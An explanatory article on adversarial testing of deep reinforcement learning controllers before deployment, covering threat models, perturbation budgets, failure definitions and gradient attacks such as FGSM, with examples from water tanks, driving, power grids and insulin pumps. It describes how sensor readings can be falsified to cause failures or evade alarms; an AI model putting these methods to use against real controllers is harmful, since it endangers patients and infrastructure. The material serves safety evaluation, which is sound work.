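# Adversarial evaluation of deep reinforcement learning policies before high-stakes deployment

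## Deep reinforcement learning policies and why average scores mislead

Adversarial evaluation of a deep reinforcement learning policy tests it against an opponent that searches for ways to make it fail. The policy is a neural network that chooses a sequence of actions and learns by trial and error rather than from worked examples. Researchers have built such policies for games, robots, driving and energy management, and in some of these tasks a bad decision can injure people. Before a policy is used for such a task, someone has to judge whether it is reliable enough. The usual evidence is its average score over many simulated runs, which is a poor guide to safety.

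### A controller that acts every second

A controller might have the job of keeping the water level in a storage tank between two marks. Every second it reads a level sensor and a flow meter, then sets the opening of the inlet valve. The *state* is the full condition of the tank and its pipes at that moment, including things no sensor measures, such as wear in the valve. The *observation* is what the controller receives, here the two sensor readings, which can be wrong. The *action* is the valve setting. After each action, the environment (the real tank or a simulation of it) moves to a new state, and the controller receives a *reward*, a number its designers chose to express what they want. They might give one point for every second the level stays between the marks and subtract 1,000 points for an overflow.

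An *episode* is one complete run. An hour-long episode contains 3,600 decisions. The *return* is the total reward over the episode, so a perfect hour earns 3,600 points. (Many algorithms also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, with γ slightly below 1.) The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into a probability for each possible action. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected return.

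A *value function* predicts return. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the policy stays in control. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the controller first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. With the tank nearly full, Q for "open the valve" is much lower than Q for "close it". The *advantage* of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better or worse it is than what the policy would normally do in that state.

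After training, the evaluator freezes the policy's weights. The policy's average return when nobody interferes is its *clean return*, which is what most papers report.

### Four algorithms, and the role of chance

Four training algorithms come up again and again in work on attacks.

The deep Q-network (DQN) learns action values, written Q. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to estimate Q for every available action from a video game's pixels. Training moved each estimate towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate for the next state. The finished policy takes the action with the highest estimate, so it requires a finite list of actions.

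A2C (advantage actor-critic) adjusts action probabilities directly. One network output, the actor, gives the probabilities, and another, the critic, estimates V. Training makes an action more likely when its advantage was positive. A2C is the synchronous version of an algorithm from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016).

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) works on the same principle but discourages large changes to the policy. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) removed the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction (20% in their best setting) from its previous value in one round of updates. They tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. It averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39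 when the incentive was left in place.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) handles continuous actions, such as opening a valve to 37.2%. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) added a bonus for randomness to the reward to encourage exploration. Training therefore favours a policy that does the task while varying its actions as much as it can.

Training with any of these algorithms depends a good deal on chance. The *training seed*, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines the network's initial weights, the exploratory actions and the order in which experience arrives. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks, which may earn nearly the same clean return but fail in different situations. Haarnoja and colleagues reported very similar performance across seeds for SAC, but they measured performance by return, so their result doesn't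 show whether the rare failures were also similar.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) measured the average number of random test episodes needed to find one failure, for five separate agents in each of two simulated tasks. In driving, where a failure was any collision with a wall, the average ranged from 200 episodes for the weakest agent to 2,700 for the strongest. For a humanoid body that had to stand without falling, it ranged from 60,000 to 180,000. A failure rate measured on one trained network therefore does not carry over to another trained the same way. Anyone deploying a policy has to test that particular policy, and claims about an algorithm require tests across many seeds.

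### Why a high average says little about safety

In the tank example, a policy might let the tank overflow in one episode out of 10,000. The penalty for each overflow is 1,000 points, so these failures lower the policy's average return by only 0.1, from 3,600 to 3,599.9. A second policy might never let the tank overflow but let the level dip below the lower mark for four seconds in every hour, which gives it an average of 3,596. Ranking the two by average return would favor the first policy, even though its overflows flood the building.

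The obvious repair is to make the penalty match the harm. Set it at 100 million points, and the true average of the first policy drops to about −6,400, which would rule it out. But the evaluator never sees the true average, only an estimate from however many episodes there was time to run. The chance that 1,000 episodes pass without a single overflow is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90.

So nine out of ten evaluations give a score of about 3,600 and have no failures. The other tenth usually contain one overflow and give a score of about −96,400, which is also far from the true average. Even with ten times as many episodes (10,000), about 37% of evaluations would have no failures.

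Uesato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. If one at-fault crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, then a policy that crashes more often than once in 100 million miles is worse than no policy. The manufacturer would have to test the car for at least that distance to be reasonably confident that its crash rate is below the limit. The same problem arose in their experiments with humanoid agents. The median agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. A tester choosing starting positions at random would need more episodes than the agent was trained on to have a 95% chance of seeing it fall. Most evaluations are far shorter than training, so most would have found no falls.

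If the overflow follows from one particular combination of starting level and inflow, an attacker who knows that combination and can bring it about can cause the failure every time, in one episode rather than 10,000. Some randomness that nobody controls may remain, which Uesato and colleagues distinguish from the conditions a tester can set, but it makes little difference. If the bad combination leads to an overflow only half the time, the chance of no overflow in ten attempts is less than one in a thousand.

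Their attacker uses only conditions that the policy could meet anyway. But an attacker who tampers with the level sensor can feed the network readings that no clean test would produce. Even an unlimited number of clean episodes would give no evidence of how the policy handles such tampering, because the average score describes a different set of inputs.

If nobody is trying to flood the tank, and conditions in service match those in the test, then one overflow in 10,000 hours seems a fair measure of the risk, and it doesn't matter that a clever opponent could cause more. But for policies that learn in simulation, the conditions often don't match. Schott and colleagues describe the gap between simulator and real world as a source of failures in its own right. A rate measured under simulated rain is a poor guide to a winter that the simulator's designers did not foresee. In network defence,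 or any other setting with a real adversary, the average rate is not a fair measure of the risk even if the simulator is accurate, because the adversary can look for the policy's weak points.

Published averages have other weaknesses unrelated to attackers. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with a rival algorithm, ACER, on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 when scores were averaged over all of training, but ACER won 28 and PPO 19 when only the last 100 episodes counted. In one 2016 comparison of learning speed, Mnih and colleagues averaged the best five of 50 runs for their own methods. This is a fair way to show what an algorithm can achieve, but it poorly predicts how the next trained network will perform.

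### Why the order of decisions matters

A controller's mistake changes the state of the tank, and every later decision starts from that state, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one picture does not affect the next. Mnih and colleagues noted in their 2013 DQN paper that the consequences of an action may show up only after many thousands of steps.

The value functions give the exact expected loss from a single altered action. Suppose the policy would take action a in state s, but a false sensor reading makes it take a′ instead, and the attacker does not interfere again. The expected loss is then V(s) − Q(s, a′). The size of the false reading affects this loss only through the action it causes. As Schott and colleagues point out, an altered observation that does not change the action at that step has no effect on the future.

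Suppose the tank's brim is at 201 cm and the policy starts to close the valve when the reading reaches 180 cm. On an ordinary day the water rises slowly. If one reading is 1 cm too low, the policy starts closing the valve a second late, when the next correct reading arrives, and no harm is done. On a day of heavy inflow, the water rises by 2 cm a second and keeps rising at that rate for the ten seconds the valve takes to shut. If the policy reacts at 180 cm, the water stops at 200 cm. If the same 1 cm error delays it by a second, the water would reach 202 cm, so the tank overflows. The error is the same size on both days, but it causes an overflow only when the water is rising fast.

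The loss can also be negative, because no trained policy is perfect and a false input will sometimes lead to a better action than the policy would otherwise have taken. Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025) built a network-defence game for *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*. In that game, the same false input tended to work against the attacker in the first two steps of an episode and did the most damage around steps 10 and 15. Measuring harm therefore requires running the episode to its end and looking at the outcome, because the number of times an attack changes the policy's action is a bad measure.

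When the attacker interferes repeatedly, the single-step losses from an undisturbed run no longer add up to the total loss, because each altered action takes the policy into states it would not otherwise have visited, and perhaps rarely visited in training. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, criticise some robust training methods for protecting each state separately and ignoring how disturbances accumulate over a run.

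### Finding failures, estimating their frequency, comparing policies

Researchers have published attacks on these policies since 2017, and calls to include attacks in evaluation followed soon after. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2018 that random testing can create "a false sense of safety". In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call for researchers to investigate vulnerabilities systematically before such systems spread through industry and safety-critical domains. Bissey and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, concluded that "adversarial evaluation schemes" are urgently needed, above all in high-stakes environments. Their own evidence comes from five trained policies in one custom-built game, so the case for urgency rests less on their data than on the general argument, which is strong enough to support it.

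People may have any of three aims when they talk about "evaluating robustness", and the aim determines what such a scheme should deliver.

*Finding failures*, which engineers call falsification, means looking for any way to make the policy fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines it as the search for a sequence of disturbances that leads the system to violate a stated requirement. It also describes a stricter variant, the search for the most likely such sequence. For the tank, that would be the most likely sequence of weather that makes it overflow. One failure shows that the policy can fail and gives the designers something to repair, but a search that finds none is not proof that the policy is safe. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a system may count as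 safe when a finite search turns up no failure, or when the estimated failure probability stays below an acceptable threshold. The first criterion is only as reliable as the search, since a weak search can miss failures and pass an unsafe system.

*Estimating how often failures occur* requires a probability under stated conditions, which a search for failures does not provide. An attacker who makes the tank overflow in ten attempts out of ten has not shown that it overflows every time it runs. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that search methods also tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. An estimate has to cover all the ways of failing, each weighted by how likely it is, which requires a believable model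 of the conditions. Rain can be modelled from past records, but it is hard to see where the probabilities would come from for a human opponent who chooses when to strike.

*Comparing policies* means finding which of several candidates is the most reliable, and clean testing can fail at this even with a large budget. Uesato and colleagues tested 50 versions of a humanoid agent, taken from successive points in its training, on random starting positions. By the end, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. When they concentrated the tests on difficult starting positions, the weak versions soon failed, and the policy selected this way was more than three times as robust.

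Comparing policies also requires a common evaluation standard, which the field does not yet have. *RoAd-RL* (2026) attributes the fragmented state of robustness evaluation to custom implementations and inconsistent protocols. Using identical attackers on every policy does not by itself make the comparison fair. Andam and colleagues found that the attacker settings that do the most damage to one policy are often ineffective against another, so a policy can appear more robust merely because nobody tuned an attack for it.

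## Specifying the attacker, the budget and the failure

A test result means little without a description of the attacker behind it. If the attacker may shift the tank's level reading by 1 cm, the controller might never let the tank overflow. If the attacker may shift it by 30 cm, there could be a flood every day. Both results can be correct, and neither compares with a result from an attacker who tampers with the valve. So the evaluator first has to write down what the attacker can touch and know, how large and how frequent its changes may be, and which outcomes count as failures. Security engineers call the description of the attacker a *threat model*. For the tank, the whole specification could be this short:

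- Channel: the level reading. The flow meter and the valve are out of reach.
- Access: the attacker has a copy of the network and sees every reading as it arrives.
- Budget: at most 2 cm of error in any reading.
- Interventions: at most 60 readings an hour, at moments the attacker chooses.
- Failure: the water rises above the brim at any time during the hour.

Someone who runs the plant can dispute any of these lines. For example, a technician might point out that the flow meter and the level sensor share a cable, so the channel is wrong and the test needs to change.

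### Channels

The channel is the point where the attacker interferes with the loop of observation, action and new state. An *observation attack* changes the observations the tested policy receives but not the true state.

In an action attack, the policy chooses a good action but the machine executes a different one. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) represents the executed action as a + δ, where a is the policy's choice and no component of δ exceeds a limit ε. Besides deliberate attacks, the paper lists control errors, outside disturbances and differences between simulator and reality as causes. If the tank policy commands 40% and the valve opens to 43%, distrusting the sensors won't help. The policy has to keep the level far enough below the brim that the error doesn't cause an overflow.

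The attacker may also change the dynamics, for instance by adding weight to a robot or making a road slippery. Or the attacker may be another agent in the environment, such as a second driver, who causes the failure through ordinary actions. Researchers call an agent trained to do this an *adversarial policy*. *GlucOS* (2024) describes an insulin delivery system designed to run untrusted dosing algorithms safely. Its threat model includes someone at a restaurant who harms the patient without hacking the system, by serving them calculated amounts of carbohydrate. The glucose sensor and pump work properly, and the dosing algorithm receives an accurate reading of a glucose level that the attacker caused.

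*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that covers most of these channels. It can disturb the observed state, the observed reward, the action or the environment, at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. The disturbances may be random noise, deliberate attacks, or changes in the robot's body or surroundings. For example, a robot's torso may grow from 0.3 to 0.5 units long, and in one task a second robot arm obstructs the first as it tries to open a door. The benchmark has more than 60 tasks, though not every task supports every disturbance. The researchers found significant weaknesses in every existing algorithm they tested, including some designed for robustness, often with only one channel disturbed. The tasks are limited to simulated robots and simple control games, so anyone evaluating a grid controller would have to build the same channels into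 a grid simulator.

An attacker who corrupts the reward can harm a policy only while it is still learning, because a frozen policy doesn't use the reward.

Tampering with training is a separate threat from test-time attacks. *GlucOS* distinguishes a trojan, which is malicious logic embedded in a model, from an adversarial attack on a model that has not been tampered with. Nie and colleagues mention *action poisoning*, in which an attacker interferes during learning so that the agent learns a policy the attacker chose. Suppose someone has trained the tank controller to open the valve fully after one particular sequence of ten flow readings. An evaluator who searches for harmful 2 cm errors in the level reading would be very unlikely to find it. A policy that passes every test-time attack may still contain a trojan, and ruling one out depends on who had access to the training data, the reward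 function and the code.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

An attacker with *white-box access* knows the policy's weights, while one with *black-box access* sees only inputs and outputs. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) objects that much of the research assumes a very strong attacker, who knows how the policy was trained, can alter its observations in real time and has the computing power to work out each alteration on the spot. Few real attackers fit this description. But a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a competent white-box search that finds no failure is stronger evidence of robustness than a black-box search that finds none. Weights can also leak after deployment, when it is too late to redo the pre-deployment test with white-box access.

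A threat model should list separately what the attacker knows about the network and which of its inputs the attacker can reach. *ROAST* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on medical monitors, does this well. Its attacker can alter data passing between a sensor and a phone app, for example through a Bluetooth flaw or malware. The attacker can also read the other data on the phone, including what the patient typed in, so it can falsify the heart rate while preserving its usual relation to blood pressure, which makes detection less likely.

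### Setting ε

The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an observation. It needs a norm (a way of measuring the size of a change) and a unit. Most of the work described here uses the L∞ norm, under which every input may change by up to ε at once. An L2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an observation of 26 numbers, an L∞ budget of 0.05 allows a change with an L2 size of up to 0.05 × √26 ≈ 0.25, about five times what an L2 budget of 0.05 allows.

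The unit causes more trouble, because most policies receive normalised inputs. The software subtracts the signal's average and divides by its standard deviation, so a normalised value of 1 means one standard deviation above average. A budget of ε = 0.075 then means 0.075 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of a car's speed signal is 4 m/s, the attacker can falsify the speed by

0.075 × 4 m/s = 0.3 m/s.

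If the gap to the car in front has a standard deviation of 20 m, an ε of 0.075 allows an error of 1.5 m. Whether that error is small depends on the sensors, so ε alone is not enough to judge it. The standard deviations also usually come from the training data. A policy trained in more varied traffic, with a speed deviation of 8 m/s, would face a speed error of 0.6 m/s at the same ε, so comparing it at equal ε with a policy trained in less varied traffic would be unfair to it.

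It's better to set the perturbation budget ε for each signal by dividing a physical error by that signal's standard deviation. If speed has a standard deviation of 4 m/s, a sensor accurate to 0.1 m/s gives ε = 0.1/4 = 0.025 for the speed input.

The physical error can be based on the sensor's accuracy or on the attacker's reach, which may differ enormously. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* describes a test rig that connects a commercial glucose sensor to a simulated patient. Over three runs with the same virtual patient, the readings were off by 3.6% on average, or 3.6 mg/dL at a true level of 100 mg/dL. A budget for sensor error should be closer to the largest error in ordinary use than to this average. The same rig also ran an attack in which a phone app overwrote the stored readings, and the sensor's accuracy doesn't limit such an attacker. *Systematically Assessing the Security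 Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) instead limits its attacker to plausible values, letting false fasting readings range from 125 to 499 mg/dL, the highest value in its patient data. Changing a true level of 100 to 499 would be an error more than 100 times the sensor's average. One ε can't represent both threats, so an evaluator who cares about both should test and report them separately.

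If the finished system has an alarm for suspicious readings, the alarm also limits the attacker. *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor*, by Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues, presents an alarm that applies a statistical test to the difference between each reading and a model's prediction. An unannounced meal also moves glucose far from the prediction, so an alarm tolerant enough to ignore meals will miss some manipulated readings. The largest manipulation it would miss is a sensible budget, provided the alarm is part of the product.

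A budget can also be too large to be informative. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that aggressive attacks can make a task effectively unsolvable, because their effects compound over an episode. The paper is concerned with training, where a policy can't learn anything from an unsolvable task. In an evaluation, a failure that no policy could have avoided doesn't help in choosing between policies, though it may still be a good reason to add a second sensor.

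### How often, and when

A limit on the size of each intervention does not determine whether the attacker interferes once or 3,600 times an hour. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), a study of driving policies, gives its attacker a finite number of interventions because real disturbances are infrequent and because constant interference would destabilise the driving policy being trained against it. Only the first reason applies to an evaluation, since the policy has already been trained.

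The timing of interventions matters at least as much as their number. According to *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), the critical moments for attacking a driving policy are few and depend on the situation, so an attacker who intervenes often wastes most of the effort. By the same reasoning, an attacker who can wait for a critical moment loses little when the evaluator cuts the allowance from 3,600 interventions to 60. Sixty interventions at random moments would be a much weaker threat than 60 at critical ones.

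Some limits on the attacker are for the evaluator's convenience. Bissey and colleagues allow one attack per simulated episode because the computation needed to simulate chains of attacks grows exponentially with their length. The tank's hour has 3,600 possible moments for a single attack but about 6.5 million possible pairs of moments for two. The limit is understandable, but the results don't cover an attacker who strikes twice.

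### What counts as a failure

A *failure property* is a checkable statement of what must not happen. Bissey and colleagues require that its value at any moment depend only on what has happened so far, and that the evaluator can compute it by the end of the episode. They allow it to use variables hidden from the policy, which is essential under an observation attack. The check must use the true water level, because the falsified reading may look normal while the water overflows.

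Loss of return is a poor substitute for such a property. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) compared two attacks that falsify voltage measurements. FGSM computes the false values in a single step, while PGD refines them over several steps. FGSM reduced the average reward more, but PGD caused substantially more voltage violations, meaning points on the network more than 5% above or below the intended voltage. An evaluator who ranked the attacks by lost reward would have mistaken the less dangerous attack for the worst case.

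Simulators don't come with suitable failure thresholds either. The UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal tests of glucose controllers, ends an episode only when glucose leaves the range of 10 to 1,000 mg/dL, as *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) explains. A policy that kept a patient at 45 mg/dL all night would therefore complete its episode normally. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and King, 2024), a poster on the same insulin system, uses much tighter bands. It counts 70 to 180 mg/dL as in range, and places glucose below 54 or above 250 in the more serious grades of low and high. These bands convert directly into failure properties. Lows and highs should have separate properties, because *GlucOS* treats low glucose as the gravest risk and nobody can remove insulin from the body once the pump has delivered it.

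Some audits measure how much a policy's decisions change without measuring harm. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) adds random noise to one blood value, creatinine, while holding the circulation measurements constant, and records how far the recommended treatment moves. A sound policy should barely react, on the assumption that creatinine is not critical to the decision. That assumption is debatable, because creatinine indicates kidney function, which matters in sepsis.

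The scoring is a bigger problem because it only compares policies with each other. Each policy with sensitivity S gets a score of 1/(1 + S), and the scores are then scaled so that the best policy gets 100%. Policies with sensitivities of 4 and 9 would score 0.2 and 0.1, which become 100% and 50%. But sensitivities of 0.04 and 1.08 would give the same two percentages. A failure property needs an absolute threshold that is fixed before the test.

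### MITRE's three realism criteria

Bissey and colleagues propose three rough criteria for keeping attacks realistic. *Feasibility* requires the false observation to describe a state the environment could be in. *Realistic perturbation* limits changes to a known and preferably small set of inputs, so that the attack could pass for a faulty sensor. *Low severity* requires that attacks, averaged over the episode, have little effect on the action an expert human would take and on the next state, so attacks that would badly mislead the expert must be rare.

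Restricting the attacks is reasonable, because an attacker who replaces every reading with nonsense will break almost any policy and the designers will learn nothing from it. But each of the three criteria also excludes attacks that would have exposed failures that matter.

Whether a reading is feasible depends on whether it can reach the policy. A broken level sensor may report −1 cm, or nothing at all. If the plant's software intercepts impossible readings first, the evaluator can leave them out. Otherwise they belong in the test, because sensors do break. Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2026), in *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, tested a deep reinforcement learning insulin controller under worst-case failures of its glucose sensor and under subtle, prolonged manipulation, and found it vulnerable to anomalous readings. A strict reading of the criteria could rule out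 the sensor failures as infeasible or too severe.

The attacker in *ROAST* can alter more than one vital sign, and adjusts them to each other so that the result looks natural. Confining this attack to fewer inputs may therefore make it easier to notice. Accidents can also affect many sensors at once, when the sensors share a power supply or a data cable.

Low severity is the hardest criterion to judge. If the sensor falsely reports an empty tank, an expert would open the valve too, so the criterion excludes the failure. Excluding such failures is reasonable when comparing two policies, but it's a mistake when deciding whether to install the system, because the building still floods. Evaluators would do better to use the criteria to label failures, and to look for failures from unrealistic attacks too but report them separately.

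### Small norm balls and natural changes

A *norm ball* is the set of all observations within ε of the true one. Many training methods aim to keep a policy's behaviour steady inside such a ball. A policy that is robust to the worst change inside the ball may still not tolerate ordinary changes, such as dimmer light or a slightly tilted camera, because these can fall far outside it. In an Atari game, for example, each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255, and a common budget is one brightness level per pixel. A player would hardly notice if the whole picture moved one pixel to the right, but a pixel at the edge of a white object on a black background would jump from 0 to 255, which is 255 times the budget.

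Korkmaz tested natural changes to the image on policies for five Atari games: shifts, small rotations, blur, changes of perspective, changes of brightness and contrast, and compression artefacts. None requires knowledge of the policy. Korkmaz measured impact from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the score falls to the game's minimum). In BankHeist, shifting the image by one pixel in each direction had an impact of 0.985, against 0.982 for an attack computed from the policy's network. In Riverraid, a slight change of perspective had an impact of 0.968, against 0.928 for the computed attack. The perspective change was also much less visible than the computed attack, according to a similarity measure designed to match human judgement.

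That measure may be unreliable. The contrast change in Riverraid multiplies each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracts 275. If values run from 0 to 255 and negative results become 0, every pixel with a value below about 115 turns black, yet by this measure the change is less visible than the computed attack.

The more controversial claim is that training against norm-bounded attacks makes policies *less* robust to natural changes. Korkmaz compared ordinary training with two such methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL. When the brightness offset varied between 3.1 and 20, the adversarially trained policy collapsed while the ordinary one was almost unaffected. With the settings fixed, the results are mixed:

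| Game and change | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| BankHeist, brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 |
| BankHeist, shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.989 |
| Pong, blur | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.0 |
| Pong, compression artefacts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.962 |

The SA-DDQN policy for BankHeist is barely affected by a blur that ruins the other two. Most of the remaining values are too close to 1 to distinguish the methods. Korkmaz reused these settings from the tests on ordinary policies and did not tune them against the others.

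The earlier paper *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) suggests a mechanism. It found that the smallest input changes that altered an SA-DDQN policy's action were smoother, broader patterns than those for ordinary policies. Adversarial training had removed some sensitivities and created others. The brightness result fits this finding, since a change in brightness affects the whole image. Blur removes fine detail, which may be why it had so little effect on SA-DDQN in BankHeist, though this doesn't extend to every method, given RADIAL's 0.985.

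Norm-bounded training is meant to give robustness only to perturbations inside a small norm ball. The evidence suggests that this robustness need not carry over to natural changes, and that policies trained this way sometimes do worse under them than ordinarily trained ones. It doesn't establish that ordinary training is safer in general. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by the same author, restates the finding but is not an independent check. Natural changes therefore need their own tests, with budgets in their own units, such as degrees of camera tilt.

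### Attack studies in driving, power grids and medicine

Driving studies usually run in simulation, where the policy observes a short list of numbers instead of camera images. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, the attacker falsifies 26 numbers that describe the motion of the car and the traffic around it. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 at two traffic densities. Its learned attacker, which is trained against the policy, plans over several steps to cause collisions. A policy trained against this attacker was significantly more robust to learned, gradient-based and random attacks. The learned attacker in *Sharpening the Spear* caused collisions at a higher rate than earlier methods.

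These set-ups are only partly plausible as models of an outside attacker. Someone with a laser or a sticker can confuse a camera, but an attacker would need access to the vehicle's software to set the computed speed of the car in the next lane. The set-ups are more convincing as deliberately pessimistic models of perception errors.

For power grids, the voltage study described above is the most informative. It used a standard test network with 123 connection points and a variant of DQN as the controller. The Powergym simulator supplied 15 patterns of electricity demand, each scaled at random to between 80% and 120%. The researchers used ten for training, two for evaluation and three for testing. With FGSM, more than 92% of the falsified voltage measurements reached the maximum allowed error. An intruder would need to control a great many meters at once to do this, which would be difficult,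 and the attack would fail MITRE's realistic-perturbation criterion unless the meters report through a shared system.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) trained an attacker with DQN against a policy that relieves overloaded lines, and mapped which parts of the grid were vulnerable to false data. The test grid has only 14 connection points and runs in Grid2Op, a simulator developed for a series of competitions. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the gap between such test cases and real grids a significant challenge, so results at this scale are more useful for showing that a method works than for certifying a controller.

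The attack in the insulin study by Chang and colleagues is the most plausible of any described here. Glucose sensors fail even without an attacker, and a 2025 review, *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, found insufficient protection in deployed systems and no specific framework for evaluating their security.

Abrar, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer*, trained a policy to adjust the settings of radiotherapy planning software so that the tumour gets its dose and the bladder and rectum are spared. Without perturbation, the policy raised the average quality score of more than 300 initial plans from 6.20 to 8.93 out of 9, and no plan ended below 7. The researchers then used FGSM to alter the policy's 300 inputs, which are points on curves showing how much of each organ receives at least a given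 dose. They describe the policy as "comparatively robust" at various levels of perturbation.

This is weak evidence of security. A dose-volume curve can only fall as the dose rises, but FGSM moves each point up or down separately, so it may produce a curve that no treatment could. The attacker would also need access to the hospital's planning software, where it could change the plan directly. A more realistic test would use errors in the organ outlines, which are drawn before planning begins.

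## Attacks on what the policy observes

At every step of an observation attack, the attacker must choose the false reading within the budget that will do the most damage by the end of the episode. The first attacks treated each step as a separate problem. Some policies that withstood them failed badly against later attacks that plan ahead.

### The attacker's decision problem

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this problem its usual mathematical form, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. The new version adds a set B(s), which contains every observation the attacker may show the policy when the true state is s. With a budget of ε,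 that means every observation within ε of s. One step goes as follows:

1. The environment is in state s.
2. The attacker chooses an observation ŝ from B(s).
3. The policy receives ŝ and takes action a with probability π(a | ŝ).
4. The environment moves from s, not from ŝ, to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and pays the reward R(s, a, s′).

If the water is at 195 cm and the attacker reports 193 cm, the policy sets the valve for 193 cm, but the water rises from 195 cm.

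Because the policy's weights are frozen, it always responds to a given observation with the same action, or with the same probabilities. For the attacker, the policy is therefore just another part of the environment, like the pipes. The attacker sees s, its action is ŝ, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and its solution is the most damaging attacker the budget allows. The expected return from state s under that attacker satisfies

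V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

For each permitted false reading, the formula combines the probability of each action, the reward it brings and the worst-case future reward from the next state. It then selects the reading with the lowest total. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the formula repeatedly converges to the exact worst case. A computer can do this for a few hundred states but not for images or continuous sensor readings, so every attack in the rest of this section is an approximation.

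Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, solved one small case exactly. An agent crosses a grid to reach a target worth +1 while avoiding traps worth −1 each. Its policy is optimal when its observations are accurate, and is stored in a table rather than a neural network. The attacker can report any of the four neighbouring cells in place of the true one. The best attacker sends the agent into a trap again and again, so the penalties grow without limit.

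A policy can therefore be fragile even when no neural network misreads its input, because the policy leaves no margin for error. When the researchers computed a policy that also uses its earlier observations and actions, it earned nearly perfect reward against the same attacker.

The 2020 paper also shows that, under attack, there may be no policy that is best from every state, because doing better from one state can require doing worse from another. The starting states may therefore affect which of two policies looks more robust, so a test report needs to include them.

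### Following the gradient

The cheapest attacks ignore the future and only try to change the present action. Take a policy with three inputs and two actions, "close" and "open", which picks the action with the higher score. Suppose the score for "close" minus the score for "open" depends on the inputs with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and is 0.2 at the moment. The policy closes the valve. An attacker who may change every input by up to ε should lower the first, raise the second and lower the third, each by the full amount. This reduces the difference by

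2ε + 1ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε,

so the policy switches to "open" once ε exceeds 0.2/3.5, or about 0.057.

Random noise is far less effective than a deliberate attack. With ε = 0.06, the attacker succeeds every time. If each of the three inputs instead gets an independent random error drawn uniformly between −0.06 and +0.06, the action changes about once in 10,000 readings, because all three errors must be near their limits and in the right direction.

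The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) applies this idea to a neural network. The gradient shows how strongly each input affects the output at the present observation, as the weights do in the example. FGSM computes it once and moves every input by ε in the harmful direction:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

J is a loss that grows as the policy's preferred action becomes less likely. If the scores are linear in the inputs, no other attack within the same L∞ budget can reduce the difference more.

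The necessary change gets smaller as the number of inputs grows. An Atari policy usually receives four images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If each had a weight of 0.01, the weights would add up to 282, and a change of about 0.0007 per pixel would close the same gap of 0.2. Real policies are about as sensitive as this estimate suggests. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested FGSM on four Atari games and three training algorithms. In many cases, an ε of 0.001, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, cut the policy's performance by half or more.

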